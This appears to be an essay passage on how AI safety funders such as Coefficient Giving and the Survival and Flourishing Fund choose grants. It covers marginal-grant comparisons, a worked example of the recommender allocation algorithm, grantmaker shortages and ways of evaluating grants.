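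Spending on political influence is the hardest to time. At the rates Cook and Corlouer assumed, research finished in 2026 would keep 89% of its value until 2030, but influence gained in 2026 would keep only 37%. That favours buying influence late, but its price is rising as AI companies spend more on politics.

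## How funders choose between the options

Even with a model of when to spend, a funder must still decide whether the next million dollars should go to a laboratory, a fellowship or a campaign. Professional grantmakers rarely estimate a probability of catastrophe to make this choice. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, they mostly rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They reserve quick calculations for narrower questions, such as how many people will attend a conference or whether a bill will pass Congress.

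Funders can often do without a full model because they compare grants with each other. If two laboratories work on the same risk and one would remove twice as much of it for the same money, that one is the better choice whether the risk is 1% or 20%. Comparing research with policy is harder, because their relative value depends on how hard alignment is. One grantmaker thinks superintelligence built with anything like current alignment theory would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe, and therefore funds only work that might delay or avert it (*My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*). A funder with Narayanan and Kapoor's views would turn down much of the same work.

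### Coefficient Giving's marginal grant

At Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker starts with a proposal from an open call, a past grantee's renewal request, or an idea for a new organisation that still needs a founder. The grantmaker then studies the plan and the team, and talks to former colleagues and neutral experts, because applicants have an incentive to look good. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he looks for the quickest reason to say no, so that he has more time for the strongest proposals.

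The funder then compares the proposal with the *marginal grant*, the weakest one it would still make with the same money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the marginal grant is $1 million for a fellowship that would add five researchers to the field. A $2 million proposal for a monitoring tool then has to do more good than ten extra researchers. If it would do only as much good as six, Coefficient Giving should turn it down, even though the tool would be useful. The grantmaker can also improve a proposal, for example by asking for a bigger plan or by holding back half the money until the team reaches a milestone. According to Coefficient Giving, a typical grant then needs active approval from only one other person.

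Coefficient also has a target for all its causes, which is that each dollar should help people at least 2,000 times as much as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If a life is valued at $10 million, that is about as cost-effective as bed nets. It is also equivalent to a quarter of a basis point per billion dollars, if only people alive today count. Shulman's rule gives 50 basis points per billion for safety spending in general, so almost any competent safety project would meet the target. A funder who believes a figure close to Shulman's needs a stricter test for AI grants, and can use the marginal grant as that test.

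### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process

Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on the judgments of several evaluators, called recommenders, rather than a single standard. It picks a new set of recommenders for each round. They estimate how much good the first dollar to each applicant would do and how quickly the value of further dollars falls, then discuss and revise their estimates. An algorithm has the recommenders take turns allocating money, each time to the applicant where that recommender thinks the next dollar would do the most good (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Tallinn decides how much of the money each recommender directs by similarly setting how much he values the first dollar they allocate and how quickly that value falls. He can also adjust the final amounts.

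In this invented example, a funder has $600,000 to give away in steps of $100,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally. The numbers are the values each recommender places on an applicant's first, second, third and fourth $100,000, regardless of who paid for the earlier steps.

| Applicant | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Fellowship | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 0, 0 |
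| Campaign group | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 9, 6, 3, 0 |

Ana starts with the laboratory, where she values the first step at 10, and Ben starts with the campaign group, where he values it at 9. Ana then gives the laboratory a second step (8), and Ben gives the campaign group its second (6). Ana values a third step for the laboratory at only 6, so she chooses the fellowship (7). Ben values the laboratory's third step at 4 and the campaign group's at 3, so he chooses the laboratory. The laboratory ends up with $300,000, the campaign group with $200,000 and the fellowship with $100,000.

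The campaign group gets a third of the money even though Ana thinks it is worthless. If the fund averaged the two sets of values instead, the campaign group would get $100,000 and the laboratory $400,000. In 2025 the fund added such an average as an artificial recommender and used it to allocate $3.58 million of the $34.33 million total.

Unusual projects are more likely to be funded when one recommender's support is enough. If each of six recommenders has an independent 30% chance of recognising an excellent but odd proposal, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. But if each has an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is a 47% chance that at least one will. Discussion should lower the risk of funding a harmful project, because the other recommenders can explain what is wrong with it.

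Recommenders can also gain by hiding what they like. If there were another $100,000 and Ana had the last turn, she would give it to the fellowship. But if Ben had pretended not to care about the laboratory, he would have used his last turn on the campaign group, and Ana would have paid for the laboratory's third step herself. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, says the fund is unusually good at getting recommenders not to game the system and at excluding those who try.

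The published amounts are a poor guide to how much recommenders disagree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows $1,561,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute from the three recommenders in the Freedom Track, and only $46,000 from the six in the Main Track. But two of those six, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, run the institute, and recommenders can't fund an organisation if they have a conflict of interest. Money from one track also makes further money from another less valuable.

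Before the recommenders see an application, one person normally has to back it with a quick advance called a Speculation Grant. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses the trusted individuals who make these grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. A full round takes six to eight months, but Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, found that recommenders had too little time for serious investigation and inevitably relied on rules of thumb. The algorithm is therefore combining guesses, although it does so sensibly.

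### Two to five times as cost-effective

Coefficient Giving claims in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it can typically point outside donors to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. It gives four reasons but no calculation, and only two of the reasons support the claim well.

Good Ventures chooses not to fund some excellent projects, such as certain conservative groups that work on AI policy. If it turns them down for reasons other than quality, the best of these projects could easily be several times as good as the weakest ones it funds.

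The second is that many groups want other funders. A right-of-centre think tank is more persuasive with right-of-centre donors, and many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. An outside dollar can then unlock about one more dollar from Good Ventures. Good Ventures would otherwise have spent that dollar on its marginal grant, so the gain is smaller than it looks. If a dollar does *v* times as much good at this group as at the marginal one, the outside donor's effect is:

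*v* + *v* − 1 = 2*v* − 1

A group 1.5 times as good as the marginal one gives a multiple of two, and a group three times as good gives a multiple of five. If the group is only as good as the marginal one, the match adds nothing.

The third reason is that new funders can correct Coefficient's blind spots. Coefficient admits that it was slow to see that better AI had made technical safety research more valuable. But this reason applies only to donors who make their own choices instead of following Coefficient's recommendations. The fourth reason, that AI safety is underfunded, makes Good Ventures' marginal dollar more valuable too, so it can't explain a gap in value between that dollar and another donor's.

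Coefficient Giving estimates both sides of the comparison and advises the donors the claim is meant to attract. In 2025 it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures across all causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. It could test the claim by matching the grants it recommended to outside donors with the weakest grants Good Ventures made in the same months. Two years later, evaluators who didn't know who had funded each grant could judge what it had achieved.

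The multiple has probably changed since October 2025. Coefficient's own spending has roughly tripled, so its marginal grants should be weaker and outside opportunities should look better by comparison. But new donors have funded some of those opportunities.

### When money isn't scarce

Extra money can raise prices instead of lowering risk. If a 10% pay rise brings in about 5% more safety researchers, doubling the salary budget would raise pay by 59% and the number of researchers by only 26%, which is a third of a doubling on a log scale. If research effort depends on the number of researchers, Shulman's rule would then give only a third of the expected benefit. Higher pay can also attract better people, and Coefficient now encourages some grantees to raise salaries for that reason.

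People who work for funders say their own time is the scarcest resource. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guessed after 20 minutes' work that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants full-time. If they handle the $1.85 billion in Manifund's table, that averages about $30 million to $60 million each. At Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (posted as lukeprog, 2026) that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year.

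Scott Alexander replied that he could name five organisations, including METR and MATS, that could each put another $10 million to good use, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes millions of dollars using temporary evaluators. Muehlhauser answered that such groups may want other funders, may be waiting for a review, or may have good uses for the money that still fall below Coefficient's standard. Coefficient is therefore short of staff partly because it investigates carefully and sets a high standard, and it could spend faster by relaxing either.

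The shortage exists even though many people apply for the jobs. Coefficient received more than 1,500 applications in that hiring round, according to a rejection email that one applicant posted. Muehlhauser says that too few candidates are good enough and that managers have little time to train them.

Good projects may be scarcer than people to evaluate them. Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, was surprised by how few excellent, ready projects it found when it looked for grants it was missing. Mowshowitz struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but by 2025 he saw more strong ones than the Survival and Flourishing Fund could support. Both accounts can be true, because a fund with $34 million runs out of money before it runs out of good applicants, while one with $1 billion may not.

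Coefficient responds by creating the missing projects, which it calls active grantmaking. Its staff decide what is needed, look for a founder and persuade that person to take the money. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists gaps such as technology to verify AI treaties and software to stop the theft of AI models. Active grantmaking takes much more staff time per dollar than reading applications, and Coefficient closed an open call for governance proposals partly to free up time for it. Aaron Scher, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, wrote that the case for hiring more grantmakers depends on whether active grantmaking works, and that he had seen no evidence to justify confidence that it does.

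In 2026 Coefficient Giving tried to ease several of these limits at once. It simplified approvals, and approved its grant for Jacob Tsimerman's mathematics institute only 12 days after the first conversation. Most of the grants over $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from this year. Larger grants need less staff time per dollar, but a mistake wastes more money. Its *Project Tailwind*, a public call for founders, adds talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals, and pitch days. The project is only a few months old, so it is too early to tell whether the organisations it starts will be any good.

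A one-year delay may also matter less than Muehlhauser suggests. On Ord's forecast, transformative AI is unlikely to arrive within the year, so most of the money would still be useful. The greater loss is the year of hiring and learning that an organisation would miss by not being funded now.

### What specialists rank highly

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, surveyed 53 specialists in 2025 on 105 areas of technical research into AI reliability and security. The specialists rated how important each area was and how much progress extra money could bring. Tests for dangerous abilities and for deception ranked near the top, as did the oversight of AI agents. METR, Apollo and Redwood do this kind of work, so the ranking fits much of current funding. Coefficient's grant to Resolution supports a different kind of work, alignment theory.

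Open Philanthropy (2025) listed 21 research areas in a call for proposals, marking its favourites with a star and those that would face a high bar with a dagger. The starred topics included jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. Applicants have a reason to propose what the funder has starred, so a later surge of work on those topics wouldn't show that researchers agree with the funder's priorities.

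Neither list compares research with training or policy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round comes closest, because its twelve recommenders could support all three. Eight organisations received more than $1 million each, together about a third of the total. By a rough classification, five work mainly on policy, forecasting or warning the public, and only one, which runs research fellowships, works mainly on technical alignment. MATS received $289,000. By contrast, two of the three largest grants that Coefficient highlighted in 2026 went to technical research.

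The two funders may still agree more than this suggests. Recommenders know what Coefficient already pays for, and policy groups often need money from other funders. So someone who thinks a laboratory matters more than a campaign can still see more value in giving an extra dollar to the campaign.

### Grants without feedback

Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe, and years without one are only weak evidence that a programme has reduced the risk. If a programme halved the risk from 2% to 1% a year, the chance of a decade without catastrophe would be 90% with the programme and 82% without it.

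Funders therefore judge grants by intermediate results, such as whether a company used a method, and they often hear about those results from people they know. Ajeya Cotra moved from Coefficient to METR, and Hazell from Coefficient to Astralis. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, which recommends grantmaking as a career in a review written by a former Coefficient employee. The think tank behind the survey of specialists has taken money from both Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn is also one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, according to *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026).

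In such a small field, a funder who avoided everyone with connections would lose most of the people who understand the work. Disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules deal with the obvious cases, but not with beliefs that funders, evaluators and grantees have all picked up from one another. Hazell adds that many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to describe, so outsiders have to take the funders' word for them.

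One proposed remedy is a scoring rubric, with fixed criteria that every evaluator applies to every proposal. The head of the Center for AI Policy, which Open Philanthropy declined to fund, argues that mainstream foundations have better methods for choosing individual grants within a field. Rubrics make judgements easier to compare, but not necessarily more accurate. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues reported that 43 reviewers used a standard scale to score 25 applications for US medical research grants, but showed no agreement about the applications' quality.

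Retrospective reviews are probably more useful, particularly of grants that went badly. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post thinks Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI looks terrible in hindsight, and called for a public account of it. To make such reviews fairer, a grantmaker could write down forecasts when approving a grant, such as a 40% chance that an AI company uses the method within two years, and somebody else could score them later. A commenter on Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, thinks that AI systems are now better forecasters than people, so a funder could also get cheap forecasts from a system with no personal ties to the applicants.

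Independent evaluation of AI safety nonprofits has barely started. *GiveWell for AI safety* describes an attempt to estimate the cost-effectiveness of donating to them, based on about 20 hours of thought, which was too little time to cover the more than 50 organisations. Mowshowitz publishes a yearly guide to nonprofits for donors, but it draws on the funding rounds in which he helped allocate Tallinn's money.

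*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* proposes a second large funder instead. It compares Coefficient's position to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer, because applicants Coefficient turns down have few alternatives. A second funder would help most if it hired people with different backgrounds. But it would also give harmful projects another chance to find money, as extra recommenders do.

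Another commenter on Muehlhauser's post suggested that Coefficient hire by setting a minimum standard and choosing at random among those who meet it. A funder could do the same with proposals close to its cutoff. If it drew lots among 40 of them and funded half, it could check two years later how many of the other 20 had found money elsewhere, and how much less the rest had achieved than the funded projects. Funders could then measure displacement, which they now guess. They would lose little by choosing at random, because they already consider these proposals about equally good.
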